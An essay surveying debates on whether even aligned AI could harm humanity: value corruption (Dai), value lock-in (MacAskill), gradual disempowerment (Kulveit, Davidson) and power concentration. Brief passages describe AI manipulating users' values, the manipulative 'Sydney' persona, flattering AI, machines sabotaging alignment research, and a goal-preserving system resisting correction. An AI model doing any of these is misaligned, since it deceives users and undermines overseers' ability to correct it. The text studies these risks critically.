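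Pointless effort is a problem for these accounts. Emptying a swimming pool with a teaspoon takes enormous perseverance, but few people would admire a life devoted to it. Hurka can reply that the task is too simple to be worth much, and Bradford can reply that the effort has some value but other achievements have more. On either reply, the usefulness of the result can still matter. Hurka thinks that success at a game deserves less admiration than equally difficult success in preventing a great evil, and he compares athletes with political reformers and medical researchers.

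The difficulty of a task also depends on who attempts it. If machines gave everyone a brilliant memory, learning a thousand phone numbers would no longer be an achievement, but people could move on to harder things, as long as they accepted limits on how they tackled them. People in a post-instrumental world could therefore still have achievements, perhaps more difficult ones than any today, but not those that Hurka ranks highest, because the machines would already have prevented the great evils.

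### A fully cared-for life

Hedonists think a person looked after completely by machines would have nothing to regret as long as she felt good. Boredom and a sense of uselessness would be bad for her, but a superintelligence could presumably relieve both. Its choice of games, friends or electrodes would matter only if one of them felt better than the others.

For desire theorists, the answer depends on what she wants. Most people want contact with reality, so a life in the tank would usually be worse for them, but the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that it would be better for the minority who want to plug in. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes a recent proposal that if you hate cats, having a cat is bad for you, not merely of no benefit. By the same reasoning, deep redundancy would harm a person who hated being useless but would not affect someone who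 never cared about being useful. A machine can satisfy a wish to play well by providing opponents, but nothing it provides can satisfy a wish to be needed, because that is a wish for other people to lack something that only she can give. If she would still have this wish after full reflection, even ideal-value alignment could meet it only through ties like the wedding speech or by leaving some need unmet.

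On an objective-list theory, the answer depends on which goods are on the list. Knowledge and friendship could flourish. If achievement is good because it is difficult and takes skill, games could supply plenty of it. But if the list also includes making a difference to other people's lives, the schoolteacher would have lost something she had when her pupils learned to write partly because of her, even if she were a superb chess player, a loyal friend and happier than she had ever been.

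## The view that an aligned system could change or freeze what people value

A superintelligence that shapes people's lives may also shape what they value, and they might then welcome a future they would once have dreaded. If it instead keeps their values fixed, it could preserve today's moral mistakes far into the future. Both dangers apply mainly to systems that follow people's instructions or satisfy their present preferences. A system aligned with what people would value on reflection (ideal-value alignment) should avoid them, provided there is a good way to work out what those values are.

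### Values outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, raised the first danger in 2018 by comparing people with machine-learning systems. A program that learned to recognize animals from photographs may do badly on cartoons, a problem known as distributional shift. Someone can also search for imperceptible changes to a photograph that make the program mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

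Dai thinks human values probably have both weaknesses. Dai had assumed that people's values fail only in rare cases, like a program with a few bugs, but the comparison suggested that people may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations.

A well-meaning machine could take people outside that range by giving them power or new experiences faster than their moral thinking can develop. It could invent entertainments that some part of the mind can't resist, as a few people already find with video games. If people asked it for help with ethics, it could give them extremely persuasive but wrong arguments.

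An aligned system could also do harm simply by searching thoroughly for what someone likes. Suppose a man has a million ways to spend an evening, and he would rate all but ten of them accurately, with scores from 0 to 10. The other ten exploit some weakness in him, so he would rate them 15 although they are worth only 2. A friend who suggests twenty evenings at random has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including one of the ten. A machine that searches the whole million for the highest rating is certain to pick one.

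Dai acknowledges that people would invent new addictions even without AI, but AI could speed up invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to live with the results. Several approaches to alignment work best on problems whose answers are relatively easy to check, and answers to philosophical problems may be harder to check. An aligned AI could therefore make this problem worse than it would be with no AI, while still being much better than an unaligned one.

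Some direct evidence supports the comparison between brains and artificial networks, but it concerns vision. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that images altered to fool machines also affect human perception. Sohl-Dickstein sometimes spends two hours scrolling through Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges existing posts, and fears what a system could do if it generated video and text for one person's brain. Brains and artificial networks seem to share some flaws, but a trick that works on vision may not work on someone's considered view of how to live.

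### Would a superintelligence foresee the damage?

A reader of Dai's post asked what a person's values could be wrong about, given that the program is wrong about the photograph because the animal really is a panda. Dai answered that if people react more or less at random to a completely alien situation, nobody should treat the reaction as their real values and try to maximize it. The reader expected to feel indifferent in such a situation rather than react at random. Dai then suggested that our values apply to our mental picture of a situation, and that the error may lie in that picture. For example, many ineffective charities might succeed by exploiting how the brain estimates the good a gift does.

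More facts would help those donors, but they might not help in another of Dai's cases. Suppose you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May you switch it off? Does it matter if you save the game first but never plan to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because it may be using resources that could do more good elsewhere. Most people have no settled view on these questions, and their answers might depend on how someone asked.

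The same reader also objected that a superintelligence would be much smarter than Dai, so it would think of the danger too and try hard to avoid it. Dai replied that under some approaches to alignment, including intent alignment and alignment with present preferences, a system would care about the problem only as much as its user does, and many users won't care.

Dai's second answer applies even to a user who worries constantly about value corruption. The system will face choices that it can't make without guidance, and it may not know how to ask without influencing the answer. Suppose the schoolteacher's machine could stop her lying awake after a bad lesson. She agrees if it describes this as relief from pointless distress, but refuses if it describes it as removing the discomfort that has made her a better teacher. Both descriptions are true, so a machine that can predict her response to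 each is in effect choosing for her. It could avoid all such choices, but then it would fail to do much of the good it could. If it is less cautious, it may corrupt her values even though it is trying hard not to.

A system can remedy missing facts by gathering more information before it acts, and the reader thought this was largely a problem of that kind. But here the system would gather the information by asking her, and asking might change her.

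Another commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, their complete values are immune to such failures, as an accurate model of those values would be. The second case overlooks that people may recognize a failure only after the harm is done. A gambler, for example, may recognize his addiction only after losing his house. To protect him, the model would have to predict what he will think afterward and give that more weight than what he is asking for now, which goes beyond doing what he wants.

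### Can explicit reasoning protect us?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people are as fragile as image-recognition programs, which can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. He expected quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in conditions unlike today's, but thought that explicit reasoning might detect the problem. Such reasoning already works in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved.

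Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers if people have enough time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only for a few who are especially good at it. In the shorter run it often fails. Dai suggested that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories are cases of people exploiting weaknesses in other people's thinking. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, since we feel confused when they disagree, but both may err in the same direction when we want something to be true. Shah mentioned a similar difficulty with machines, where an image altered to fool one network tends to fool networks with other designs, so combining several gives little protection. On balance, Shah accepted that some wrong arguments probably work on people as adversarial examples work on machines, though the past success of explicit reasoning made this less obvious.

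That success is good evidence about new surroundings but much weaker evidence about a deliberate search for arguments that would persuade us, because until recently only humans carried out such searches.

Someone else trusted instinct more than reasoning. They argued that if a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops its believers. Dai replied that instincts developed in a narrow range of conditions, and later decided that instinct and reasoning should serve as safety checks on each other.

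Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment Dai's argument challenges, also agreed that some inputs make people behave badly and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and mostly about which problems deserve attention first. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt values, building systems that excel at helping people clarify what they want, and setting careful defaults for technologies that could manipulate their users. The participants differed more about how common and urgent the problem is than about whether it exists.

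Dai described a second problem, in which someone uses an AI to deliberately change other people's values. The attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has started to act in the attacker's interest. Defense is harder because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. A person could refuse all contact, even with friends who might be repeating what a machine told them, but would then learn nothing from anyone. Simple, fixed values therefore have an advantage over complex, uncertain ones, because people who are sure they already know what matters lose little by blocking every message that might change their minds.

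Shah saw this as one of many harms that competing aligned systems could cause and wondered why Dai had singled out values. Dai answered that superintelligences might become good enough at cooperating to avoid most conflicts, perhaps by merging. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect each side's power beforehand, which might favor the simpler values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), Shah called this plausible but was not confident either way.

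### Before and after years of care

Even without an attacker, it can be hard to tell whether someone's values have become worse. Suppose a woman is choosing between an independent life and one in which a machine looks after her. She rates each out of 10 before the care begins, and again after several years of it:

| | Independent life | Cared-for life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before care | 10 | 6 | Independence is better by 4 |
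| After years of care | 4 | 9 | Care is better by 5 |

Her later self is grateful to the machine, though her earlier self would say it had ruined her life. Suppose she would have kept her first ratings if the machine had left her alone. Then she will approve of whichever life she gets, so the machine can't justify its decision by predicting that she will thank it later.

Philosophers discuss a related problem, adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that poor and mistreated people often learn to want very little, so their contentment doesn't show that they are living well. The woman's case is unusual because she has adapted to comfort, and nobody has taken anything from her that she still wants.

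Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city. If she prefers the country again after moving back, she has probably only adapted to her surroundings. If she still prefers the city, she may have learned something by trying both. One could test the woman the same way by stopping her care for a few years. If her ratings returned to 10 and 6, she had probably only adapted. If they stayed at 4 and 9, she might have learned that care is better, or she might have become unable to manage without it. The test would also require the machine to impose on her a life she currently rates at 4.

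Perhaps the machine should follow her earlier values and leave her independent. Nothing it does to her later can change that verdict, so this rule protects strongly against manipulation. But the rule also makes the machine ignore what people learn. If a man believed at 20 that women shouldn't vote and changed his mind at 40, the machine would still act on his first opinion. The rule also gives no guidance about children born after the machine arrives, who have no earlier values. One of Dai's readers added that the longer people live alongside AI, the harder it becomes to work out what they would have valued without it.

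If the machine follows her later values instead, it has to choose which ones, since they depend on what it does. It could compare the two lives by how highly she would rate each one after living it. Independence then scores 10 and care scores 9. But if the machine could make her slightly more contented with care, so that she rated it 11, care would score higher. A system that aims at high ratings would do best with someone who rated lying still at 100. The comparison also assumes that a 10 from one self means the same as a 10 from the other, which is hard to check.

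The last rule is to ask what she would value if she were fully informed and had reflected well. Her earlier self might learn that care is less stifling than she feared, and revise her ratings to 8 for independence and 7 for care. Her later self might remember what she used to enjoy, and revise hers to 7 and 6. Both would then slightly prefer independence, and it would no longer matter when the machine asked. This rule is the most attractive of the three because it allows for her being wrong at either time. But her later self might revise her ratings only to 5 and 8, and the two selves would still disagree.

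It may also be impossible to fully inform her in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people so deeply that they can't know beforehand what those experiences will be like. If years of care are like that, the machine could fully inform the earlier self only by giving her those years, or something very like them, and by then she would have become the later self.

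### Freezing today's mistakes

A machine could avoid corrupting people's values by keeping them exactly as they are. Shah objects in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that values can change for the better as well as for the worse, and hopes to have different preferences after learning more. Under value lock-in, one set of values governs the future and people can no longer revise it. Aristotle defended slavery, and a machine that preserved the values of his Athens might still be enforcing it.

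Lasting control of this kind has never been possible, because rulers die and their successors reinterpret their wishes. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would make it possible. Such systems could preserve a detailed statement of almost any values without error, and institutions built from them could pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

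MacAskill discusses other ways in which this century could determine the future's course, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and technology that lets people permanently redesign themselves. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so much of how good the future will be could be settled within a lifetime. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgment, not the output of a model, but if it is roughly right, alignment research could succeed and still leave most of this problem unsolved.

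Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* calls it an exaggeration to say that values could be locked in forever, because he expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from alien civilizations in about a billion years. That would be too late to help people who lived under the power before then. Hanson also notes that MacAskill, who worries that competition between cultures can entrench values too, wants a central power that can limit such competition and stop change for a while. But a power strong enough to do this could also lock in its own values.

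In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) consider the suffering that could result from locking in today's values. They distinguish people misusing AI from misaligned AI that escapes human control, and argue that writers on AI safety have overlooked a third danger, uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. By "aligned" they mean faithful to the values and practices of existing societies, which is closest to alignment with present preferences. Such a system might expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of other work. It might also create many more human lives like present ones, including those with severe chronic pain.

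They present these as scenarios and give no probabilities. The factory farming scenario is the easiest to believe, since factory farming already exists on an enormous scale and a machine that made it cheaper would give customers what they want. People who write rules for AI are not doing much to prevent this. A study on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests, and that the few documents that mention animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

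In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can copy themselves quickly and live in places where humans can't. Early decisions about their rights could therefore affect most of the beings who will ever live. Companies that profit from owning AI systems have a reason to train them not to ask for rights, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

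But people who want to correct society's errors may be mistaken too, so replacing today's values with theirs could lock in a different mistake. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many AI developers are utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines. Leighton and Veldran want societies to give the prevention of suffering much more priority, yet their list of dangers includes a machine that eliminates all sentient life out of benevolence. A system that cared only about preventing suffering would have a simple argument for doing that, since no suffering would remain.

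### Keeping values open to revision

MacAskill would prefer systems that want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call caring about the good *de dicto*. Suppose Aristotle's contemporaries had built one machine to preserve Athenian households, slaves included, and another to do what is good, and had told the second that slavery was acceptable. A sound argument against slavery would give the second machine a reason to listen, but the first would have no reason to act on it. By goal-content integrity, the first would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

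MacAskill considers a good enough method of moral reflection an easier target than a good enough set of moral views, because a somewhat wrong method may correct itself, while a wrong moral view is more likely to preserve itself. This is an advantage, but not every faulty method corrects itself. If a system reconsidered its views only when someone affected by them presented an objection, it would never receive one from animals such as hens, and its own procedure would give it no way to discover that this was a problem.

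MacAskill also doubts that companies will build such machines, because companies want models that make predictable moral judgments, stay close to the status quo and avoid controversy. They also have a safety reason not to build them, since people may find it harder to correct or control a machine that acts on its own moral conclusions.

Temporary laws and agreements can also keep people's options open. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill gives the more recent example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He suggests similar expiry dates for decisions about AI rights and the resources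 of space, perhaps based on the amount of computation done rather than the time elapsed, since machines may bring about a great deal of change in a few years.

Expiry dates protect against lock-in only if the people who vote on renewal can still judge the arrangement fairly. The woman who came to prefer being cared for would renew her care every time. A society whose values had changed in the same way could vote freely every 19 years without ever reconsidering the arrangement.

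Better advice might help, and MacAskill thinks people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He would like AI advisers to challenge their users' aims where appropriate, as a president's advisers of good character should. He also proposes an independent agency that would rate models on whether they help people form correct beliefs and make good decisions. The agency could test whether a model gives accurate facts and makes an issue easier to understand. But on moral questions, where Dai's concern is most serious, it would have no list of correct answers to check against.

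### Which reflection counts?

Defenders of ideal-value alignment can reply that it already includes moral growth. If the Athenians would have rejected slavery on reflection, a system that followed their coherent extrapolated volition would have freed the slaves. This repeats the by-definition argument, which works if every sensible way of reflecting leads to the same conclusions.

But there are several sensible ways to reflect, and they might lead to different conclusions. In a society that eats factory-farmed meat, for example, the system could predict what people would want if each of them learned all the facts about animal minds and thought alone for a hundred years. Perhaps most would demand much better farms but go on eating meat. The system could instead predict what they would want if they had also felt what the animals feel. They might then want to abolish animal farming and even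 stop wild animals from eating one another. Or it could predict what they would decide if they all debated until they agreed, which might be to abolish animal farming but leave wild nature alone.

Dai proposed that an AI could make reflection safer by taking as its ultimate goal whatever a group of idealized people would conclude. The group could, for instance, be detailed computer emulations of human brains living together in a familiar and supportive place where nobody could manipulate them. Running these emulations might be impractical at first, so the AI would learn from real people as the best available evidence of what the group would conclude. If those people became corrupted, the AI could later stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly.

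Shah replied that people who face a situation may understand it better than people who reason about it from a safe distance. Christiano pointed out that the idealized people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. But they might avoid a terrible experience, such as torture, even if it would teach them something they needed to know. Christiano also mentioned Dai's concern that they might look after themselves instead of the real people they were supposed to represent, and another writer's suggestion that they might behave differently if they concluded they were in a simulation.

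Agreement could also come from society itself rather than from a machine's model of it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought considers whether most people might converge on the right moral view and act on it, or whether a few might hold it and compromise with everyone else. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports the view, from a later essay in the same series, that humanity would very possibly still miss the best futures. If it does, a system that faithfully represents everyone's reflection would have no single conclusion to follow.

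Designers would have to choose a method of reflection using the values they have now, so today's moral errors could affect even ideal-value alignment from the start. They could reduce this risk by running several methods and having the system act only where the results agree. In the example of the farms, all three methods would lead the system to end the cruelest practices, and it could leave the question of wild animals open. But some wild animals would starve while the system waited, and the methods give different answers about whether that is acceptable.

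## The view that aligning each system does not protect humanity as a whole

A good method of reflection would guide only the systems that used it, and a world with advanced AI will probably contain many systems working for different people, companies and governments. Each could serve its own user faithfully while together they produced an outcome nobody wanted.

Suppose every parent at the teacher's school has a loyal machine that writes a polite, well-argued appeal whenever their child gets a poor grade. Appeals rise from five a term to five hundred. The teacher can't read them all, so her own machine answers them, and soon the machines are settling the grades among themselves. A parent who dislikes this can stop appealing, but then only their own child loses marks.

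Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could slowly and permanently lose control of its future without any machine trying to seize power. Their argument is about systems with intent alignment, which try to do what their operators want, but it applies equally well to systems that satisfy people's present preferences.

### Institutions that need people

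Economies, cultures and states often treat people badly, but Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions broadly give people what they want. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. More importantly, the institutions have always depended on people to function. This dependence has protected people even from institutions they couldn't control, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

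Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. They serve her because she can pay, which she can do mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of economic output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. If AI could do the complicated tasks too, employers would no longer need people, and most households would lose their main income. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so good wages in the meantime would be little reassurance.

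Competition would speed this up. A firm that has a person check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Firms can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions but place few such burdens on machines. And once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, so the replacement will happen sooner.

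People could become richer and still lose influence. Suppose they receive all of an economy's income today, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They would then receive 2 percent of the total, and the other 98 percent would pay for things they didn't ask for, such as computing centers that serve other computing centers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs. If machine-run businesses bid up the price of land fiftyfold, a doubled income would buy only a twenty-fifth as much land as before, though entertainment might cost almost nothing.

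Culture, which in the paper includes beliefs and values as well as art, has depended on people in a different way. Ideas can spread by helping the people who hold them or by exploiting human weaknesses, but they have always needed living people to pass them on. A movement that destroyed its followers therefore usually disappeared with them. Once machines can create, select and spread ideas, an ideology hostile to people could survive without human believers.

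The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm and spread partly because people found it fascinating, so it shows only that machines can help preserve a piece of culture. Speed may be a greater danger, because societies took decades to learn to recognize mass spam and online radicalization, and AI could invent new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

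States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to this need, because rulers wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, or stage a coup if the government mistreats their families. Automated forces would remove these checks. Citizens might enjoy less crime and better public services and keep voting, but the government would lose little by ignoring them.

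### How one loss leads to another

A state could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens would depend on the state for money just when the state, no longer dependent on them for revenue, had fewer reasons to listen to them. A state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would need power over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever the machines had persuaded them to believe. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

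*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because people use the values they learn from it to govern the economy and the state. It says recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

Replacement may also begin while people still have their jobs. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines alone. If the humans in those teams defer to the AI so much that the results no longer reflect their values, and the teams still win because they are faster, human values will gradually lose influence over important work that people nominally still do.

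These mechanisms depend on AI becoming able to do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios generally assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep some bargaining power. But a long pause would help only if it came early enough, and competition gives companies and states reasons to avoid one.

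In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects this process to happen by default even if AI is aligned to its users and developers, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Kulveit and colleagues are less definite about the odds but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) agrees that culture would lose an old safeguard once people were no longer economically necessary, but he doubts that the process would disempower everyone if the AI systems were aligned. He calls his notes rough and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper, but they raise most of the important objections.

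People would lose their wages, but some would still own land, factories and computers. If machines earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Aligned machines could invest for them, so the owners wouldn't need to be clever investors. If machines did earn wages, companies could keep making more machines until those wages fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. Competition doesn't require machines to own anything, because an owner can let a machine run a business without supervision and keep the profits.

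This protects only people who own something, so Davidson suggests that the state give everyone some capital, require them to keep it invested, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing the state to approve a new payment every year.

Owners would also be customers, so even if machines made most films and wrote most books, people with money would decide which ones succeeded. Davidson expects that people who let AI exploit them would do visibly badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

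Davidson's strongest point is about the state. A few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies, and if alignment works, they can have superintelligent advisers that tell them the truth. The advisers would warn them if they were on course to lose power, and they would have good reason to change course. Davidson grants that ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but he finds it hard to see how these leaders would.

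Davidson also denies that handing decisions to machines is necessarily a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned machine might serve their interests better than they would. He compares insisting that humans decide to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Because the process is gradual, people would have time to understand it and could use AI to respond. If the machines were slightly misaligned, millions of them could spend years improving alignment research. If that failed because the machines were sabotaging it, the danger would be the familiar one of machines seeking power.

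Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave power with a small group of humans. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His guess is far from Mowshowitz's view.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that the argument still holds if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Kulveit agreed that if "aligned" means carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, the convincing versions of the argument do rely on misalignment. Davidson answered that even the first kind of alignment would make him much less worried about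 gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson objected that this is already true, so moving from wages to investment income needn't make people more dependent on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People who live entirely on capital would all be in the pensioner's position. Davidson's plan for universal investment would give everyone an income, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it.

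Many people may also be unable to buy the best investments. In 2025 the law kept most Americans and Canadians from buying shares in the leading AI companies, which were privately owned. But such laws restrict machines at least as much as people, so they are better evidence of a future wealth gap between a few rich people and everyone else than of one between machines and all humans.

Another of Kulveit's examples is the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs for the king around the 13th century. It still collects them in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in how the government spends the money. A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way after seeing what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the history of monarchy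 looks more like a violent takeover in some places followed by surrender in others.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a better example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but other people captured most of the new wealth. Davidson's investors, however, would have machines that could find every new opportunity for them, which the aristocrats didn't have. Most of the aristocrats also stayed comfortable, so the example gives people more reason to fear losing influence than to fear starving.

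Kulveit argued that what customers want comes largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. People with hardly any money already influence very rich people through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson replied that humans would own the machines producing the culture. But people can own a machine without wanting what it makes. Shareholders of a company that floods the internet with clickbait, for example, may dislike clickbait and still want the profits.

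The reader who had objected to the example of the kings also recalled that French aristocrats read Voltaire, even though he attacked their privileges, because he was far wittier than anyone who defended them. AI could change this by making very entertaining work cheap to produce. Even a group that funded 1 percent of that work could then offer people something almost as engaging as the other 99 percent, and people might prefer the version on their side. This would protect them, unless they had already come to like the other side's ideas.

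The dispute about the state depends on whom its AI systems obey. Kulveit thinks they might serve the institution rather than any person in it. The president would then approve decisions that the systems had prepared for the good of the government, much as a modern king signs laws. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the systems serving the institution and change the systems' goals. They might, but an official who could personally redirect the whole government would already have the power of a dictator.

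Davidson also describes a scenario that counts against his own view, in which truthful AI advisers exist but hardly anyone uses them. People enjoy AI that flatters them, so companies sell it. Companies stop offering honest systems because those systems embarrass them by describing the harm their products do. Governments prefer advice that justifies their policies. More and more people come to believe that machines deserve to inherit the future, which makes it easier for them to defend what they are already doing. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubted it because companies have to make AI truthful where customers can check it, that honesty may carry over to other subjects, and the companies' own staff would want good advice.

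### Two loyal advisers

Even honest advice might not prevent the loss. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their armies and industries or hand both over to machines. Human control is slower, so a country that keeps it while its rival doesn't will fall behind. The scores show how well each country does, with A's score first:

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over control |
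|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A hands over control | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping people in charge is cooperation and handing over control is defection. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A's perfectly loyal adviser will therefore recommend defecting whatever B does, and B's adviser will recommend the same. Both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The advisers can warn their leaders that this will happen, but if only one leader acts on the warning, that leader's country gets 0.

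An adviser that cared equally about people in both countries would add the two scores. If the other country cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting a total of 5. If the other country defects, the totals are 5 and 2. So this adviser always recommends cooperation, and if both countries had one, they would reach the best result. Humanity's extrapolated volition needn't be a simple sum, but the example shows why advisers aligned with it could stop a process that advisers loyal to their own countries can't. Such alignment would have to be widespread, though, because if only A had such an adviser, A would get 0 and B would get 5. Over many years, the country with the better values would lose most of its influence.

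Davidson expects leaders to escape the dilemma because they will face each other many times. Suppose each country cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let the discount factor *d* be the value today of one point in the next round, so that at *d* = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 now. Permanent cooperation is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A country that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so a loyal adviser would now recommend cooperation.

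Leaders who care about their own future should easily meet this condition in ordinary politics. They might not meet it in a race for superintelligence, because one round could decide the outcome. If they value the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one but think it has only an even chance of happening, their effective discount factor is 0.45, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

The threat of retaliation also works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. If a country can defect for several rounds before anyone notices, it collects 5 points in each of them, and cooperation requires more patience:

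| Rounds before the other side discovers the defection | Smallest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Smarter advisers could make such bargains easier by designing better inspections and noticing violations sooner, but they could also help their own side hide violations. Arguing against his own position, Davidson describes an especially difficult version of this problem. Before A's system can trust a promise from B's system, it has to inspect that system's code and training data. B refuses because A's system might pass the secrets to A. To rule that out, B would have to inspect A's system first, and A refuses for the same reason.

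Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation either. If each side expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating, however patient they are. Another coauthor of the paper added that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains from a bargain, so each side may hold out for more. The same coauthor thought leaders might knowingly accept a deal that left them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gave everything to their machines, a deal that a loyal adviser would help them make.

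Better advisers probably would help, because many human conflicts result from ignorance and misjudgment. Davidson is right that a few leaders can agree more easily than twenty companies and several blocs of countries. But their agreement would protect only the people they chose to include, and they could agree to share power only among themselves.

### Machines that serve a few people

A dictator today needs many other people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss an argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich that aligned AGI would remove this dependence. A system that is far more capable than any human and does whatever its operators want would give them more power than any technology does today. They could use it to defeat rivals, watch the population or persuade people to accept them as rulers.

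Putting good people in charge of obedient AI would only postpone the problem, because power might change them or worse people might replace them. Obedient AI would remain dangerous for as long as it existed, whereas the danger from misaligned AI would largely pass once engineers knew how to align it. A liberal democracy could reserve obedient AI for elected leaders and set legal limits on its use. But if the AI obeyed the leader rather than the law, it would be like an army loyal to one person, and everyone else would have to enforce the limits against it.

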